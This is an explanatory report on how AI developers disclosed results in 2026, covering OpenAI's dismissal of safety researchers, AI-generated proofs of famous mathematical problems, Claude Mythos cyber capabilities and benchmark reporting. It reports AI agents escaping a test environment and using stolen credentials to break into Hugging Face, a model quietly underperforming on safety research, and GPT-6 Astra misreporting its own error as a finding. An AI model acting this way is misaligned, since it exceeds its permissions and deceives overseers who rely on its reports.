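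DeepMind's six-month delay on publishing new methods protects a commercial lead and applies to good and bad news alike. Blocking a paper because it makes Gemini look bad is selective disclosure, and it would distort what outsiders believe about the model. The evidence of such blocking comes from anonymous current and former staff, and nobody outside the company can count papers that never appeared. The delay also harms safety. Outsiders found the weakness in superhuman Go programs only because DeepMind's papers had been detailed enough for others to build similar programs and attack them.

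### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The most public dispute over researchers' freedom began with an accident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

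About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026), but it did not say what any of the three had done.

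The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the three say the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

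Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models *monitorable*, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He says board members and senior executives knew about the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang's case is different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

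The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The letter confirms that Wang opened an email she should not have seen, that Balesni shared edited documents in his work with other companies, and that Korbak was in close contact with outside investigators while OpenAI was still writing its policies. OpenAI could consider this a breach of policy even if the researchers sincerely believed they had permission. The letter is more credible because it gives specific details that OpenAI could contradict, but the three researchers are defending their reputations. A company may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees' conduct. Without the policies and the messages, an outsider can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

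There is also no evidence that OpenAI used them to suppress a finding, since METR had already published its report. The more plausible harm is to later investigations. Outside evaluators learn which documents and test results to ask for largely by talking to employees. In Dye's terms, outsiders learn from those conversations whether a result exists, which makes it harder to hide. Employees who are unsure what they may say will reasonably say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Clear rules would help OpenAI too, because it could then cite the rule that someone had broken.

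### An unflattering report and the reasons for withholding

In November 2026, OpenAI also published evidence against itself, reporting that one of its models did worse work on safety research without saying so. Under the simple disclosure models, a company would keep such a finding quiet. Smith notes that managers in ordinary businesses also publish more bad news than these models predict, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid being sued for hiding it. Either motive would help outsiders. But OpenAI chose to publish this finding, and readers cannot know how many others it has withheld.

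Developers cite misuse, security and competition as their main reasons for withholding information, and each justifies some omissions. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous instructions. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because later models may be trained on them. The danger of misuse can even justify withholding a model from most customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But a developer can keep the questions secret and still publish the score, the number of attempts and the score that would have caused concern.

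Security justifies withholding less information than it might seem to. Describing every defence against the theft of a model's weights would help thieves, but eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed enough about those defences to earn the point for that question. The eight included Google and Anthropic, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

The most convincing reason for keeping training methods and data secret is that rivals could copy them. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have another reason not to describe their data. Both reasons apply much less to risk tests. A rival that reads how often a model gives dangerous advice learns little about how to build a better one, though it may find the number useful in sales.

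One way to judge a developer's reason for withholding a result is to ask whether the developer would also have withheld a favourable one. Publishing weapons-related questions is equally dangerous whether the model passed or failed, so a company that cites misuse should be just as discreet about reassuring scores. Laws in California and the European Union now require companies to report some of this information. Where companies still have a choice, concerns about misuse, security and competition can explain many of the gaps in their reports, but they do not explain why OpenAI left out what result would have changed its mind about o3.

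## Famous mathematical problems solved by unreleased models, 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive mistook existing solutions to ten Erdős problems, found through a literature search, for new ones. In 2026, models unavailable to the public solved problems that were still open, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous in mathematics. Computers checked many of the proofs line by line, so outsiders could soon be confident in the theorems, but they learned much less about how often the models failed.

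In February, in its first test of the year, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had solved them but not published the answers. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) covered the attempts at all ten, so readers knew how many problems the model had tried. According to The Stack, OpenAI thought the model might have solved five. But the rules did not allow human help, and OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model during the attempts without keeping clear transcripts. They later found a technique that needed no such help, though they had tried it on only one proof.

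Around the end of July, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If there were nine failures for every solution, the cost per solution, including failures, would be closer to $20,000.

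### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = ν∆**u** − ∇*p* + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and **f** any external force. Engineers and weather forecasters use these equations, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the answer.

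The official Navier–Stokes problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. In statements A and B, a smooth flow with no external force stays smooth forever, in unbounded space (A) or periodically repeating space (B). In statements C and D, which allow a smooth external force, a flow can break down in those two settings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of C and D. In the reported proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force then sets up a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

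The difficulty lies in the word "smooth". For any flow at all, one can rearrange the equation to find a force that would produce it:

**f** = ∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** − ν∆**u** + ∇*p*

If the speed becomes infinite, the terms on the right usually do too, and so does the force. An infinite force would build the infinity into the problem from the start. The model had to find a flow whose growing terms cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. The proof meets the prize's conditions, but it doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down with no external force, which many people would consider the real question.

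Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had already developed the general approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a flow with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, which was the remaining obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

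### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

OpenAI had been training its new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on every Millennium problem still open and a few other problems. They ran many copies as agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Some groups of agents worked on statements A and B and others on C and D, so OpenAI was looking for both possible answers.

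The agents also worked on easier problems, and in about 50 hours nearly 100 of them proved that the Euler equations can break down with no external force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others and switched to a better-trained version of the model when it became available. A group of about 10,000 agents completed the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

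The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's estimate of millions of dollars.

OpenAI first described its Navier-Stokes result on a call with reporters. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, objected that outsiders could not check it. OpenAI then released the paper and the Lean proof the same day, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

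OpenAI's account of the work was more detailed than those for most earlier showcases. The company disclosed that people had steered the agents at several points and that it had tried all six open Millennium problems. Readers still could not calculate a success rate, because OpenAI announced a solution to one problem but had taken agents off the other five partway through, so those five cannot fairly be counted as failures.

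### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been pursuing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach for about a year with the help of language models. According to Scientific American, they proved on 15 August that the Euler equations can break down. Their proof, unlike the one OpenAI's agents found, used a smooth external force. By 22 August they had checked it in Lean and planned to spend longer on a readable version. When they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress, they rushed out three papers just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster called one of the three "AI slop" and apologised for it.

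Buckmaster accused OpenAI of rushing to pursue a research direction that it had learned about from their work. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also asked whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have played a part. He alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to make their exchanges public, Bubeck asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?"

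OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort, but says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says it contacted them after finishing the Lean proof on 6 September, believing they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It says it then learned that their result was about the Euler equations, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. It denies seeing their work before publication or looking at their user data. However, it wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

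The two teams' methods don't settle whether OpenAI copied. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that, according to Bubeck, OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by completely different means. Howlett adds that the model's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The similarity is weak evidence of copying because both teams could have learned the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI would also have had little reason to assign agents to statements A and B if it already knew the answer was a breakdown.

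It is harder to tell from outside whether the training data included the pair's work. OpenAI began training the model almost two weeks after their breakthrough, so the dates don't rule out some influence. An independent auditor could search the training data and access records for their work, but until someone does, the public has only OpenAI's assurance. The alleged conversation about authorship would reflect badly on Bubeck if it happened as Buckmaster says, but it isn't evidence about where the proof came from.

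Even if OpenAI saw none of their work, the rumour was useful, because a company choosing among famous problems learns a great deal from hearing that someone has just made a breakthrough on one. Terence Tao, in remarks reproduced by Willison (2026), worried about the effect on open science. If a rumour can set off a huge computing effort before the original researchers have finished, they have good reason to stop telling colleagues about promising ideas.

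### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration objecting to how AI companies were using their subject. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the full text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 other people signed it within a week. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

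The medallists object to companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark. They argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. Solving the problem was only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. If companies pursue solutions for their own sake, the proxy may stop working, and a flood of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". The signatories also criticise rushed announcements that leave no time for a proper write-up or for crediting earlier work.

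Rodney Brooks's distinction between performance and competence applies here because a model may produce a proof without anyone gaining the understanding that usually comes with one. The Navier–Stokes proof was a recent example of the medallists' complaint about credit, since it depended heavily on work by two people little known outside the field.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thought their objections would become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb, and regularly use theorems they haven't fully digested. He also argues that if a celebrated problem turns out to be fairly easy for a machine with enough computing power, that is itself a discovery.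 Nguyen works for a company that competes for such results, but his historical point is sound. It addresses the worry about understanding better than it addresses the complaints about haste and credit, which a company could fix without giving up any theorems.

Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, made a different criticism in the same post. He agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they published. He wrote that it would be strange to blame machines for being efficient at what universities had asked for.

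Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others try to understand so that they can solve problems. He saw room for both and feared that the declaration could imply that the second attitude was wrong. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him free and early access to models but had never paid him. Language models had also removed one of the main reasons for his Cambridge group's work, which was trying to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it.

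In his post, Gowers recommended Daniel Litt as one of the wisest commentators on mathematics and AI. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) had described a talk he gave at an OpenAI meeting in August. He started from the premise that AI would become better than people at mathematics, then told a story in which mathematical progress still stalls. He meant the story as a warning about existing trends, not a forecast, since he expects mathematicians to adapt.

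Neither the signatories nor their critics had explained what a company should do with a proof it already has. There is a strong case for releasing it, because while it stays private, other people may spend months on a problem that is already solved, and nobody else can check the argument or build on it. By late September this was a practical question, because OpenAI had said it had many more results but had not given the details.

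### The Advisory Group's recommendations

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent body instead, and invited others to join. That body, AGMAI, published *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 21 September. Its nine members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, and AGMAI says none of them is paid for the work.

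Martin Hairer joined AGMAI although he had signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) criticised recent releases for "abject levels of scholarship" and argued that mathematicians who refused to say how to do better could hardly complain. He expected the companies' publicity departments to use whatever the group said, and accepted that the companies could ignore its advice.

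AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest is advice for companies that run such tests anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply: posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody yet understands the proof, the company should search the literature for related ideas and credit them, produce a readable version, and help pay for the work of understanding it. Existing non-profit institutions should decide who gets the money.

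The group also asked how the company obtained each result. A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the manuscripts fell into 372 groups of results and that the model had received about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. The table combines its description with OpenAI's.

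| What the Advisory Group asked for | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| The model's name | "Internal frontier model", with no name |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| The time taken and estimated cost | Computing measured in ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours on average |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |
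| Lean proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by non-profits | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI partly followed most of these recommendations and gave mathematicians far more than it had in July. Of what it left out, the prompts matter most. A prompt that only states the problem is very different from one that suggests a method, and readers could check which kind OpenAI had used only in the ten cases where it published the prompt. Withholding prompts for problems already solved does little to prevent misuse. The prompts might help rivals somewhat, but OpenAI evidently considered ten of them safe to publish.

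The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had founded in September, rejected the whole exercise in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the Advisory Group while ignoring the group's request to stop, and called the release "a demonstration of power". The first charge is fair, because following the group's advice on how to publish does not amount to having its approval. But the association did not address what OpenAI should have done with the proofs once it had them, and the Advisory Group wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible.

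In a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on 27 October, the Advisory Group asked OpenAI to publish another result immediately. OpenAI had been waiting for a complete Lean proof, which it said it now had, and the group saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". The group had asked for Lean proofs, except where they would cause unacceptable delays.

### From 372 results to a success rate

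Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, an imperfect measure of how often the model solves an open problem. OpenAI deserves credit for making this calculation possible, because a reader who saw only the 722 manuscripts might have thought the model could solve almost anything.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions in 63% of the 372 results and special cases in another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of 4,000. A special case may still be an important theorem, so whether to count only full solutions depends on the purpose.

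The true rate could also be higher. If OpenAI left out correct solutions that it considered too minor to publish, the model solved more than 372 problems. A hundred such omissions would raise the rate to 11.8%.

The number of attempts also matters. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This rules out an effort like the Navier–Stokes one for most of the 372, but it does not rule out a second try at the problems the model failed. If the model had two independent tries at every problem, with the same chance of success each time, a total of 9.3% would mean only 4.8% per try. At least one important result, a 199-page paper about the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

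The problems also differed greatly in difficulty and fame. The release included claimed solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important on one list. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, that is a rate of 18%, and the model would then have got results on only about 8% of the other 3,500. It seems odd that the model did better on the more important problems. Perhaps importance and difficulty are less closely related than people assume, or the famous problems have a richer literature for a model to use. OpenAI may also have given them more computing power. Outsiders can't distinguish these explanations without results for each of the 4,000 problems.

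For the same reason, the 9.3% is not directly comparable with the 45% that Leech and colleagues give for an earlier OpenAI announcement. A model's rate can fall because its developer has chosen harder problems. The October figure does show that the model failed on most of the problems it tried, although it still produced more significant mathematics in one release than any research group could expect to.

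There is some independent evidence of such ability outside OpenAI. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026), a professor at Ohio State University, describes how anyone can give a public model, such as Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, a link to a lesser-known open problem, add a few words of encouragement and wait an hour or two. Anderson is wry about this way of doing research, but it lets outsiders choose the problems and count the failures.

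### What a Lean proof settles

A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a referee's opinion. The computer rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a person only needs to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. This can be easy, as with the zeta-function paper, whose main theorem takes nine lines in Lean and uses the standard definition from the language's shared library. But four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems.

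The results without Lean proofs needed ordinary checking, and some had errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. These counts include only errors found within four days, so the total could be higher. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs, and in November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean, estimated that about 45% of the papers had computer-checkable code.

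Errors can also spread from one manuscript to another. One paper concerns an algorithm for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of a famous problem posed by David Hilbert. Its proof depends on two other results from the same release. If each of the three arguments independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

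Even a perfect Lean proof doesn't show how often the model failed. The Navier–Stokes theorem would be just as true whether OpenAI had tried one problem or a million, so readers need a record of the failures to judge how often the model succeeds. A Lean proof also doesn't show who had the ideas. Lean would accept it whether the agents had worked it out unaided or a mathematician had typed in the crucial step. According to OpenAI's own account, the agents wrote the Navier–Stokes proof, while staff chose when to concentrate on the problem and which ideas to pass between groups. Readers need the prompts and transcripts to judge how independently the model worked.

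### Proofs from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The zeta-function result in OpenAI's October release was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function have real part exactly ½. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above ⅞. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

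The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks, which it described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed it again, along with a 76,000-line version that had followed on 25 November. Mathematicians have a more realistic chance of understanding the shorter version.

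Anthropic and Google DeepMind made two more announcements on 2 December. Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. An internal model proved the answer is no by constructing a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the Spanish-language site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers. One proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of algebraic objects called class groups, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

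The Advisory Group's questions apply to these results too. The table covers the model, the part that people played and the computer check.

| Result | Model | What people did | Computer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Alpöge guided the approach until near the end | Lean proof, certified by the Lean community |
| Invariant subspace problem | Internal Anthropic model | Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument | Formal version passed proof checkers |
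| A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 | The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents | Main theorems checked |

All three did well on the recommendation that is easiest to verify. The group's other recommendations (on prompts, time, cost, failed problems and the choice of problem) matter more for single results like these than for a large release, because readers cannot tell from one theorem how many other problems the company tried.

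The invariant subspace paper is also the easiest of the three to fit into ordinary mathematical practice, because it is only five pages long and specialists can read it, explain it in seminars and take responsibility for it. The original Riemann proof was far too long for anyone to read.

The other two results are harder to interpret as evidence about the models because experts guided the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that the model did more than carry out his instructions, but he had already spent a year using language models on hard problems in analysis. Pagano also knew the subject in which he guided DeepMind's agents. To find out how much the guidance contributed, the companies could give the same models the same problems without it, or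 let other mathematicians test the models on conjectures of their own choosing.

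## Judging models the public cannot use, 2026

Outsiders can check a proof without using the model that wrote it, but it is much harder for them to check a claim that an unreleased model can break into computers or do a company's research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made claims of both kinds. What they disclosed and withheld led outsiders to overrate AI in some respects and underrate it in others.

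### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their defences. Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free usage. It said the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that other models would soon have similar abilities. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but said in a statement quoted by the vendor WaveSpeedAI that its "eventual goal" was to let customers use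 models of this class safely.

OpenAI had given a similar reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019, but Anthropic had better evidence because the makers of the software could confirm the flaws. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Others suspected that the announcement was meant as publicity. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by Marcus, quotes a commentator who complained that Anthropic had announced a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate, and accused the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The commentator also thought it unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. The complaint about missing conditions was fair, but the charge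 about motive is harder to assess. The warning was good advertising, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds very capable. But a company that sincerely believed the warning would also have issued it, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model.

Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Podcast host Rob Wiblin's organisation had published a video about the danger within days of the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the odds that he had been too alarmist at 50/50.

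### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills an attacker needs, finding flaws in software and exploiting them. Finding a flaw might mean spotting a line of code that mishandles memory. Exploiting it would then mean working out an input that uses the mistake to crash the program or take control of it. On 11 June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill separately.

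The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measured this skill, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members had a much stronger one. Other comparisons relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, which left little room for the better model to score higher. These sceptics had underrated Mythos Preview partly because they could not run the April version.

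The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and an organisation that searches three times as much code with an old model could find three times as many flaws. Separating the two effects would require testing an old model and a new one on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws that was still hard enough for the best models.

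The users' reports were mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the tools the project had used before, but those tools had already scanned curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

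Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a "step up" over earlier models, with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. But Quinn, a technology journalist, reported that the institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This gap mattered because Anthropic's partners included companies with some of the best defences in the world.

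### What wider access added

On 9 June, two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky request, they pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ranked Fable 5 first on a test of real-world work tasks, with Opus 4.8 taking over on only 2% of them.

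This supported Anthropic's claim that it had a very capable model, but it did little to test the warning about hacking, because ordinary customers could not freely use the model's hacking ability. The best evidence on hacking still came from organisations with special access. For example, the security company Irregular built a test of complete attacks, in which Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%.

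By December, AISI had partly answered the question it left open in April. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The result bears out Anthropic's prediction that other developers' models would soon be dangerous too, but it does not show that these models could beat an alert security team.

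### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 drops a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to explore and work out what to do. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The ARC Prize Foundation verified the score. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI.

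The earlier GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with an adapter too. MindStudio, a software company, explains that the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. It considers using the adapter reasonable if OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, normally work that way, but objects to OpenAI's launch chart, which showed the 99.9% next to scores that older models had earned under less favourable conditions.

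The 100% score is more relevant to a customer whose product preserves the model's reasoning, because it is closer to the performance they will get. Someone comparing developers needs a common setup, and on the standard one Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, almost nine points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. A reader who saw only the 100% would have ranked Astra higher. Fable 5.2 might also do better with a setup adapted to it, so the standard scores do not show which model is better under ideal conditions.

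Even the lower score is a very large improvement in eight months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also cautioned that mastering the test did not prove general intelligence.

### Models at work for Epoch AI

People tend to expect a model that does well on one hard task to be good at others. Epoch AI tested this on work its own staff do. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a *rubric*, a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

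In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper points out that this does not mean AI could do 65% of the work, since Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It did not notice its mistake and presented the missing answers as a finding about the tested models.

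A second round in November covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of standard tests. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

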